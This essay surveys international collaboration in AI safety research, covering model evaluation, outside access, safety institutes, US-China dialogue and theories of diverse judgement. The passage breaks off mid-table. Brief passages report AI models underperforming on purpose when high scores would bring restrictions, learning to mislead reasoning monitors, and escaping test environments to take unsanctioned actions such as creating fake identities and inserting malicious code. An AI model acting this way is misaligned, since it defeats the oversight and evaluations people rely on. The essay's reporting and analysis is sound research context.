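# International collaboration and diversity of perspectives in AI safety research

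## What is AI safety research, and how did it become an international effort?

AI safety research is technical work on finding, measuring and reducing harm from artificial intelligence systems, including systems that act against their developers' intentions. It began in a small community, mostly American and British. Today companies, universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes in many countries do it, often together. For example, scientists write joint surveys of the evidence, and government laboratories run joint tests of models. These arrangements reflect a belief that the research goes better when many independent groups, disciplines and countries take part.

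### What the systems are and how they go wrong

The most advanced AI models are general-purpose, so a single model can write text, produce computer code, analyse images and answer questions in medicine or law. Models gain these abilities through training rather than hand-written rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Developers start with a network of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights, or parameters. A large model has billions or trillions of them. The developers run vast amounts of text, images and other data through the network, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage rewards answers that people rate highly or that a program confirms are correct,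 as in mathematics. If the developers then connect the model to tools such as a web browser and a place to run code, it becomes an agent that can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision.

So developers choose what to reward, and find out afterwards what the model has learned. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback on answers made models better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate.

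Some harm comes from misuse, where a person uses a working model for malicious purposes, such as breaking into computers or planning a biological weapon. In a malfunction, the model fails the people who rely on it by inventing facts, writing faulty code or giving misleading advice. The extreme malfunction is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues treat its likelihood and timing as uncertain, and this uncertainty is one reason researchers give it such different weights.

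### The main kinds of research

Evaluation is the structured testing of what a model can do or how it behaves. A test may be a set of exam questions, or a study of how much more a would-be attacker could do with a model than without it. One open question is how to test a model that can distinguish a test from real use. In experiments that Bengio and colleagues review, models scored lower on capability tests when the experimenters told them that high scores would bring restrictions.

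Work on training methods tries to make the model itself safer. The main technique rewards outputs that human raters prefer, but a known side effect is that models learn to flatter the user. Other researchers filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to make a finished model "unlearn" it. One research question is whether they can remove knowledge of pathogens so thoroughly that someone else cannot train it back in. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify their parameters, and no developer can recall them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), written with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes this question among its priorities.

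Interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal activity to explain its outputs. For example, they ask whether some pattern of activity indicates a deceptive answer, and whether a detector built on that pattern still works in situations its builders did not foresee. According to Bengio and colleagues, existing detectors of this kind are not robust, and interpretability methods in general depend on large simplifying assumptions.

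Monitoring deals with the model once it is running. Filters can block harmful requests and replies. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which a second program can read for signs of trouble. But results so far indicate that penalising a model whenever its written reasoning looks bad can teach it to mislead the monitor while the bad behaviour continues.

Since any of these safeguards can fail, some researchers work on preparing society for failures. Casper and Mindermann gave this "societal resilience" its own heading in 2026, beside risk assessment, development and control, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A typical question is whether the people who maintain critical software can repair flaws faster than attackers using AI can find them. This has become urgent because, according to Casper and Mindermann,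 new models have increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent.

### Who does the work, and who gets to see the models

The contributors to the Singapore document are a fair cross-section of the field. They include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, academics from Berkeley, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore, staff of non-profits such as FAR.AI and Palisade Research, and people from the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and conduct or fund safety research, though some now use other names.

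These groups do not work on equal terms. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a university that doubts a company's safety results cannot build a comparable model to check them. The companies also do not release some of their best systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was heavily using a model internally in August 2026 that it did not plan to release.

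What outside evaluators can learn about an AI model depends on the kind of access they get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the replies. Grey-box access includes some of the model's internals, and white-box access includes everything, with the ability to retrain the model. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, for days rather than weeks. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

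This weakens the tests. An evaluator who can use only the finished product tests the model and its safety filters together, and the filters can hide what the model would do if someone bypassed them. A cap on requests may allow too few runs for a statistically meaningful result. A report that finds no danger can then mean either that there is none or that the evaluators missed it. The companies have reasons for caution. A careless or malicious evaluator could leak trade secrets or a method for defeating the safeguards, and supervising evaluators takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and other practices from older industries could address most of these concerns.

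*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that third-party access "remains dependent on developer discretion". This is true even for a government. The British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They write that in September 2026, news broke that the White House had asked the companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

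Open-weight models partly solve the problem of access for outside researchers, because anyone who has the weights can study them without permission. But these models lag behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that on hacking tasks, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### From a small community to a network of governments

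People worried about AI's dangers before AI safety was a research field. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, in which the British government explained its new institute to the public, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." In the 2000s a few philosophers and computer scientists studied these dangers at places such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Californian group that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. During the 2010s OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind in London formed safety teams, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley.

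International involvement in AI safety grew quickly in the autumn of 2023. That October, scientists from China and the West met for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety and called for coordinated global action on research and governance, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI, 2023). Days later, on 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration addresses the opportunities and risks of the most advanced AI and the need to face them together, and its signatories include both the United States and China (UK government, 2023).

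The summit led to technical work as well as the political declaration. Ministers told the UK Parliament of a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the forerunner of the *International AI Safety Report*. On 2 November Britain turned its temporary Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* lists the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among its partners. The United States announced its own institute within NIST, its national standards agency. The British institute was set up to do research and, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* noted at the time, would not regulate or make government policy.

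The institutes then began to work together. By May 2024 the AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) had an agreement to work with its American counterpart, a new partnership with Canada's and plans for an office in San Francisco. It had also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. Later that month, at a second summit in Seoul, governments said they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety. On 21 November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published its mission statement in San Francisco, on behalf of institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The Network, which has since changed its name, already had results from a first joint test. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes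 In November* described China, which had signed at Bletchley, as "notable by its absence".

### Capable models and imperfect methods

Two years later, the institutes face much stronger models. Casper and Mindermann report that models now outscore experts with doctorates on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company said that only trusted testers would at first get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities.

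Some safety tests have themselves caused incidents. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without authorisation. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. The British institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into a public software project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These episodes fall short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, since people could still stop the tests. But they exposed failures in sealed test environments, which are one of the field's basic tools.

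OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August, while Anthropic held that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Confidence within the industry is limited. In September, Fortune (2026) published a warning that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, or make them pursue what their developers intend, and have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

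Outside reviewers Casper and Mindermann have a similar complaint. They say behaviour that undermines oversight is already a major practical problem for safety testing, and that developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, which makes the supervision harder for people to check. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if anyone had applied them.

### Two claims

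Bengio and colleagues report a common view that risk assessments find more when they include independent review and people from several disciplines and affected communities. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside reviewers can expose blind spots in a company's own tests because they bring different expertise and methods. Casper and Mindermann argue that working across borders also helps. Companies and nations compete over what AI can do, they write, but research on managing its risks is often in their mutual interest, at least away from sensitive trade secrets. Their argument is about producing shared knowledge, and whether governments can also agree on rules is a separate question.

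The claims can conflict. Groups are independent, in the sense that matters here, to the degree that their errors are uncorrelated, and people who work closely together may come to share errors. For example, several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the British evaluation software, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like it to become the industry standard. Common software saves effort, but a flaw in how it runs a test could appear in every user's results.

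Some of the same people also worked on several of these efforts. Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the October 2023 dialogue, sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, and worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio as chair and the others as senior advisers. They come from three countries and have different outlooks, and nothing suggests that they share a particular mistake. Still, agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than agreement among groups with no members in common.

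## How does sharing research differ from agreeing common rules?

Officials and researchers use the word "cooperation" both for two laboratories testing the same model and for ministers signing the same document. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge a shared view or agree to pursue a common goal independently and in parallel, and they collaborate when they pursue the goal jointly. Bucknall and colleagues note in a footnote that scholars disagree on these terms, and that work in international relations and in management science reaches different conclusions. A government that promises "collaboration" may therefore mean what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination.

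Research collaboration produces technical knowledge, such as a shared test or dataset, while in regulatory coordination governments agree on principles, rules or commitments about how people may build and use AI. Either can be done jointly or in parallel. Research is often joint, and regulation is often parallel because each state passes its own laws. But two universities can divide up a research agenda and never meet, and states can carry out a rule jointly. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, using sensors with a resolution fixed in advance.

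### A ministers' statement and a model test

Bucknall and colleagues' example of coordination is the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, issued on 22 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, the second AI safety summit. In it, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union "reaffirm our shared intent" to guide AI towards good uses. That sentence does not oblige them to work together, and much of the statement is similar. The ministers recognise that severe risks could come from models that help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and from models that evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They accept a role in setting up frameworks to manage such risks "in our respective jurisdictions".

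Other paragraphs fit the coordination label less well because they describe plans for collaboration. The same ministers planned to share evaluation datasets through their AI safety institutes and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. They also planned to work with companies and academics on thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. The UK government presented the statement as one in which countries "agree concrete steps". A day earlier, at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), leaders of ten countries and the European Union had issued a political commitment about research, which affirmed the importance of both "coordination and collaboration" in advancing the science of AI safety.

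The example of collaboration is a test of OpenAI's o1 model that the American and British AI safety institutes ran shortly before its public release in December 2024. This example is also an imperfect fit, because it comes close to the definition of coordination. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) write that each institute "ran independent tests" and that they worked together on the methods and the interpretation. NIST's shorter overview, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, calls the tests "separate but complementary". The exercise was joint in that both institutes had access to o1 before its release, compared it with a common set of earlier models and published one report. The American institute also ran its hacking tests with agents built on Inspect, the British evaluation software.

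The two institutes got different results when they tested o1 on hacking. The Americans used 40 public challenges and counted how many a model solved at least once in ten attempts. o1 solved 45 per cent, against 35 per cent for the best earlier model. The British used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. According to the technical report, o1 only tied with the best earlier model on apprentice-level tasks, at 46 per cent, and did worse on easier ones, at 79 per cent against 90. These results may not conflict, because the two sets of challenges were different and the standard error on the American figure is about eight percentage points by the institutes' formula for uncertainty. The institutes did not need to settle the matter before publishing both results and describing how they got them.

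If a minister rejects a sentence in a common statement, the negotiators have to change it, drop it or lose that minister's signature.

Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. NIST's overview gives o1's score on the British apprentice-level tasks as 36 per cent, but the technical report gives it as 46. O1 ties with the older model if it scored 46 per cent, but does clearly worse if it scored 36. Anyone who compares the two documents can notice the discrepancy, though only the institutes can say which figure is right.

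### What each activity needs in order to work

The contrast between these two documents extends to research collaboration and regulatory coordination more generally.

| | Research collaboration | Regulatory coordination |
|---|---|---|
| What people produce | Tests, datasets, tools and scientific assessments | Principles, rules and commitments |
| Who must consent | The researchers, their funders and whoever controls the model or data | Every government that signs, and often its legislature if the rule is to bind |
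| What disagreement does | Often helps, because conflicting results expose weak methods | Blocks the text or pushes negotiators towards vaguer wording |
| How others check success | They repeat the test or criticise its method | They look for changes in law and behaviour, or send inspectors |
| What happens to those who stay out | They can use published results, but miss private data and practical experience | They avoid the obligations, may undercut those who accept them, and lose a say in the wording |
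| What survives a change of government | Published results and personal contacts, but not always public funding | Binding law until someone repeals it; new leaders can drop a statement of intent at once |

Sharing research requires more permission than the table suggests. The institutes needed OpenAI's permission to test o1 before its release. Bucknall and colleagues describe how academics working with partners in a rival country typically have to check those partners against sanctions lists and consult export control lists. Outsiders also don't always get to see the results. The British institute chose not to publish its findings on o1's biological capabilities, so that part of the public report relies only on American tests.

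The success of the ministers' statement is harder to check because it has no procedure for finding out whether a signatory has done what it intended. Governments can write such procedures, as the Open Skies members did, but they then have to agree on what inspectors may see.

The Seoul summit shows how participation can differ between sharing research and agreeing common rules. China took part in the summit, according to Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), but it is not among the 27 countries in the ministerial statement. Chinese scientists did contribute to the interim scientific report on AI safety published for the summit, which had contributors from 30 countries. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, notes that the report does not promote a single definition of AI safety and is open about uncertainties. The institute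 argues that scientists are more comfortable with uncertainty than political leaders, who are under pressure to sound sure. This is one case, and China may have stayed off the ministers' list for reasons unrelated to the statement's wording.

### How experts can change what governments want

The best-known account in political science of how research can lead to common rules comes from Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on international policy. Haas asked how officials know what their state's interests are when they do not understand the technical problem, whereas many theories of world politics take those interests as given and explain how states pursue them. He argued that officials learn their interests partly from an epistemic community, a network of professionals who are recognised experts in some field and whose knowledge of it carries authority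 in policymaking.

The members can come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common. They hold the same basic values, which give them a reason to act. They share beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help. They use the same standards to judge whether knowledge is valid. And they apply their skills to a common set of problems, presumably because they think this will make people better off.

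Experts begin to influence policy when officials are uncertain. Before governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, for example, they had to respond to a suspected threat to something invisible, miles above the ground. Officials in this position need experts to explain how the process works and what would follow from each course of action, because raw data and guesses about other states' intentions are not enough. Officials use these explanations to work out what their country should want, and may then influence other governments. If the experts also gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view becomes part of the institutions' routine and can outlast the political conditions that first led officials to consider it.

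Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, reviews cases in which scholars think experts helped governments agree common rules. A group of American arms control experts helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. In trade talks, specialists persuaded governments to include services in a general agreement, though those governments had not previously discussed services as "trade". The specialists' influence then faded. But Cross notes that later research was sparse and mostly examined single cases, often of scientists or economists. One sceptic deliberately chose an easy test, the European Union's policy on acid rain, and concluded that experts are more likely to have influence in the early stages of policy-making.

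Haas wrote that whether a state acts on expert advice still depends strongly on the international distribution of power. He also concluded, from a study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from the centre of politics. Advanced AI is not an obviously favourable case for expert influence, because governments treat it as a source of military and economic strength.

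This theory is also in tension with the argument for independent research. Cross hypothesizes that a more cohesive epistemic community will have more influence on policy. But members of a cohesive group share assumptions, so they are more likely to make the same errors. Haas himself warned in a footnote that a common understanding can have serious unintended consequences even when its holders mean well. He cited work on the "cult of the offensive", the belief in the advantage of attacking that took hold before the First World War. AI safety researchers do not yet seem to be a cohesive community in Haas's sense, since they disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. This disagreement probably reduces their influence with governments somewhat, but it makes the points they agree on more informative.

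### Did research grow while policy collapsed?

In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li argues that under the second Trump administration, policy cooperation between the United States and China broke down while cooperation on AI governance research intensified. Li is a recent master's graduate in international relations, and the essay was a runner-up in the student-oriented China blog's annual contest. It presents an argument rather than a systematic study.

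The evidence for the breakdown is solid but limited. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025. The next month the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which 61 countries and blocs supported. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September a senior White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

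Li's evidence for the growth of research is mainly meetings and the documents they produced. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held twelve rounds of a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts) on AI and security since 2019, funded by private foundations. The dialogue produced a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms. The International Dialogues on AI Safety met five times from October 2023. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that its organisers say is not a policy document, had 88 signatories from 11 countries in 2025. Li also mentions a workshop at Fudan University in March 2026 and a new Chinese network for AI safety research.

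These examples show that contacts survived, but they are weaker evidence that research cooperation grew. The essay has no count of joint projects before and after January 2025. The Brookings dialogue, the first edition of the glossary and the Beijing meeting that drew up "red lines" for AI all predate that month. The Chinese network brings together Chinese institutions, so its founding is not in itself international cooperation. The red lines are statements about what developers should not allow, such as AI that replicates itself autonomously, so they resemble draft rules more than a research finding.

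Joint papers would be a better measure of cooperation, and there were plenty of them before the political freeze. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. Most American work in the field had no foreign co-authors, though. Their figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so they don't show whether joint work rose or fell afterwards.

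Li argues that research ties have survived because both countries face the same technical risks, no mature international body assesses those risks, and researchers who once worked together now hold posts in several countries. He also thinks independence from government money helped. Climate cooperation depended on presidential support and shrank when Trump withdrew it, whereas private foundations paid for much of the AI dialogue. This is plausible, but the claim about international assessment needs qualifying, because scientists from many countries already assess the risks together in the *International AI Safety Report*.

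Another part of the essay is now out of date. Li wrote that no bilateral framework for AI cooperation had followed the presidents' meeting in October 2025, and that none might follow during this administration. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By late September they had held the administration's first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Officials from the two countries had previously met on the subject in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. At another summit in September, according to the White House, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*). According to the Chinese account, President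 Xi Jinping said the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

None of this amounts to common rules. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the leaders finished their September summit without a formal AI agreement. Still, a little policy cooperation had continued, and it revived faster than Li expected. He had predicted in his essay that research would help make such a revival possible, but no public evidence shows that the dialogues or the glossary led the governments to resume talks. The former officials in Chow's report gave a different reason for talking, that Washington would learn about China's advances and weaknesses.

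Li writes that American researchers who attend these dialogues work largely apart from the people who advise Congress on AI strategy, and that there is no channel for bringing the glossary's definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency. In Haas's terms, the experts can offer an interpretation but have no place inside the institutions. Chinese researchers are closer to their government and have more influence at home, but that closeness leaves Western colleagues wondering whether a co-author is giving an independent opinion or an official one.

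### Standards, safety frameworks and incident definitions

Some documents fall between shared research and common rules. Technical standards, companies' safety frameworks and definitions of an "AI incident" all record what researchers have learned about good practice, in a form that others are supposed to follow. Bucknall and colleagues call these protocols and consider them comparatively safe for rivals to work on together, since the contents are mostly common knowledge already. But they warn that because protocols codify knowledge, they can become more politicised than pure research, and the science may suffer.

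Agreeing common rules differs from sharing research because everyone has to use the same version. Suppose two countries have each developed a procedure for testing models, and the procedures are about equally good. If both adopt the first country's procedure, the first country saves three units of cost, because its companies already comply, and the second saves one. If both adopt the second country's, the savings are reversed. If each keeps its own, neither saves anything. Research can show that a common procedure is better than two, and it could settle the choice if one procedure caught more faults. When research doesn't settle the choice, the countries have to bargain over who adjusts. The political scientist Stephen Krasner analysed this kind of problem in a 1991 study of global communications.

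Technical standards can also acquire legal force. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese actors were largely responsible for pushing certain telecommunications standards through an international body, then used these rules to justify imposing the standards on foreign companies in China. They add that such misuse is the exception, and that the most influential standards bodies still work well. Cryptography is a more encouraging precedent. Countries agreed on common security standards through the International Organization for Standardization and kept their own implementations private.

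Safety frameworks are documents in which AI developers explain how they will identify severe risks and what they will do about them. Developers wrote the early ones themselves, and other companies promised to do the same in voluntary commitments made at Seoul. In China, 17 companies signed a separate set of commitments organised by a government-linked think tank. Researchers can estimate how much a model would help someone trying to build a biological weapon, but they cannot derive from that estimate how much help is too much. That depends on how a society weighs the danger against the model's benefits, and on who would face the danger and who would benefit. The thresholds for severe risk that ministers at Seoul planned to identify therefore require both a measurement and a political judgement.

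The new channel between Washington and Beijing illustrates a similar problem with incident definitions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

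Researchers and governments would probably define a serious incident differently, even if they agreed on every fact. Researchers would want a broad definition that includes near misses, because existing public databases rely on news reports and miss much of what happens inside companies. A government that has to report its own companies' failures to a rival has reason to prefer a narrow one. For example, the cases in which American models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026 are valuable data for researchers, but an official who alerted Beijing to them would also be admitting security weaknesses at leading American laboratories.

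### Whether research is ever politically neutral

Critics of this distinction would say that politics enters before anyone drafts a standard, when researchers decide what to study. Chatham House favours dialogue led by scientists, but it also writes that "AI safety is political" because countries mean different things by safety. Canada, the United States, Britain and the European Union started from individual rights and democratic values, while China more explicitly defines the risks in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. Scientists also have political biases, and politicians can co-opt or reframe their work, or blame it for unpopular decisions.

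Haas's theory supports part of this objection. He lists shared values first in his description of an epistemic community, and he treats control over knowledge as a form of power. In the o1 test, for example, the institutes examined hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and the American side had help from the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security. Those are reasonable choices for governments worried about attacks. A ministry worried mainly about discrimination or social unrest would have tested something else and learned different things about the same model.

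The objection is much less persuasive when applied to results. The model o1 solved 45 per cent of a particular set of 40 challenges. That result is the same whatever the politics of the people who chose them, and a critic with access to the model could run the challenges again. Political influence over which questions get studied is harder to correct, because if nobody funds work on a problem, there are no results to check.

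To handle these differences, scholars from Cambridge and Beijing suggest separating the areas that need global consensus from those where cultural variation deserves protection. Their summary, published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), attributes mistrust between regions partly to misunderstanding and recommends translating key papers, rotating the location of conferences and setting up exchanges. Their example of an area that needs consensus is safety standards, but states have a history of bargaining for advantage over standards, and a Chinese official who counts social stability as part of safety would include more in them than a Canadian official would.

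## Why would many independent perspectives catch more errors?

Suppose a developer sends a new model to five reviewers, and each has a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw. Each reviewer therefore has a 70 per cent chance of missing it. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. The chance that at least one finds it is then about 83 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a single reviewer.

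This works because only one reviewer has to find the flaw. A reviewer who discovers a prompt that gets dangerous instructions out of the model can send it to the other four, who can run it themselves. Adding a weak reviewer to such a group never lowers the chance of finding the flaw, but it does add false alarms, which somebody has to check. If each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there, five reviewers produce at least one false report 41 per cent of the time.

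The figure of 83 per cent depends heavily on independence. If flaws come in two equally common kinds, and all five reviewers use a method that finds 60 per cent of one kind and none of the other, each reviewer still finds 30 per cent of all flaws. But the five together find only 49 per cent, and adding more such reviewers could never raise that above half. If two of the five switch to a method that finds 60 per cent of only the neglected kind, each reviewer's score stays the same, but the group finds 89 per cent. This is better than independence would give, because each method can find the kind of flaw that the other always misses.

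A reviewer's overall success rate is a poor measure of how much they would add to a group. Their contribution depends on the share of flaws they would find among those everyone else missed.

### When a group has to vote

Many safety judgements cannot be settled with a working example. If a panel has to decide whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, the member who is right may be unable to prove it to the rest. The classic result for such cases is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its premises in modern form. The group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct regardless of the vote. Each judge has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the judges are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these conditions, an odd-numbered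 group becomes more likely to be right as it grows, and the probability approaches certainty.

Five judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time reach a correct majority decision about 84 per cent of the time, and eleven do so about 92 per cent of the time. The effect reverses when judges are worse than a coin toss. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right about 32 per cent of the time, so one judge would be better.

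Voting also differs from searching because adding weaker members can make the result less accurate. Three independent judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time give a correct majority in 97 per cent of cases. Adding two who are right 55 per cent of the time lowers that figure to 93 per cent. The new judges do better than chance, but they sometimes outvote more accurate ones. An institution that wants many perspectives therefore has reason to use them for finding problems, and to be more careful about giving each an equal vote on the answer.

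### Why people who never meet can make the same mistake

Judges who do not talk to one another are usually still not independent, because common causes affect their judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these causes include shared evidence, language, concepts, methods and hypotheses. For example, two laboratories that both use Inspect, the British evaluation software, could share an error without ever being in contact.

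Statisticians measure this with the correlation ρ between two judges' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. Suppose n judges each estimate some quantity, such as the chance that a safeguard will fail. Each estimate has variance σ², a measure of its typical squared error if the judges are right on average. Every pair of judges has correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

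σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Each judge's error can be modelled as the sum of a common part and an independent part. The common part makes up a share ρ of the variance and is identical for everyone, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The independent parts make up the remaining 1 − ρ, and averaging over n judges divides their variance by n.

With ten judges and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.55σ². Two independent judges would have a variance of 0.5σ², so ten correlated judges are worth fewer than two independent ones, and even a million would be worth just under two. The variance is much lower if the same ten people belong to several schools of thought, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each school and none between schools.

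| How the ten judges divide | Variance of their average | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| One school of ten | 0.55σ² | 1.8 |
| Two schools of five | 0.30σ² | 3.3 |
| Five schools of two | 0.15σ² | 6.7 |
| Ten unrelated judges | 0.10σ² | 10 |

Adding people who share assumptions therefore achieves very little. Adding an eleventh judge to a group of ten from the same school raises the group's value from 1.82 independent judges to 1.83. Adding an outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.82, if whoever combines the estimates gives the outsider proper weight. People would be tempted to weight all eleven judges equally, which wastes most of the benefit.

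These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows ρ for AI safety researchers. The formula also leaves out bias. If every judge underestimates a risk by the same amount, the average is too low by that amount no matter how many judges there are.

The jury theorem has a similar limit. Later versions allow for questions on which the available evidence misleads most people who examine it carefully. In these versions, larger groups still do better but never become infallible. If the shared evidence is misleading on one question in five, a panel's accuracy approaches 80 per cent as the panel grows. To raise that limit, someone has to collect different evidence.

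When people share their sources in discussion, each of them knows more, but their judgements also become more alike. A panel can get some of the benefits of both discussion and independent judgement if members write down their own assessments before they talk.

### The Hong-Page theorem

Suppose an organisation with a hard problem has tested 1,000 capable applicants and can hire either the 20 with the highest scores or 20 chosen at random. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page gave conditions under which the random group does better.

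Their main evidence was a computer simulation in which 2,000 points on a circle each had a random value between 0 and 100. A "problem solver" is a list of three step lengths, each between 1 and 12. A solver with the list (1, 4, 11) checks the point one step ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same for four steps and eleven, repeating the list until none of its steps leads to a higher value. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one got stuck, and the search ends when no solver can find a higher value.

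In one typical run, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 working alone, and ten random solvers averaged 85.6. Working as groups, the random solvers scored 94.7 and the best solvers 93.2. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. Over 50 trials, the random group led by about two points on average, and by about two and a half when Hong and Page allowed steps of up to 20. The lead shrank to about one point when they doubled the group size, because the group of top scorers was then more varied.

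Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the logic. Its premises, including one that they left out and critics later supplied, are:

- All solvers agree on which of any two solutions is better, no two solutions are equally good, and one is the best.
- A solver never makes a solution worse, and gains nothing from a second attempt at the point where it stopped.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
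- At every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can find an improvement.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.

One group is drawn at random from this pool, with repeats allowed. Another group of the same size consists of the best members of a much larger random draw. The conclusion is that, with probability one, there are group sizes for which the random group beats the group of the best.

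*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four solutions. The table shows which solution each solver reaches from each starting point.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
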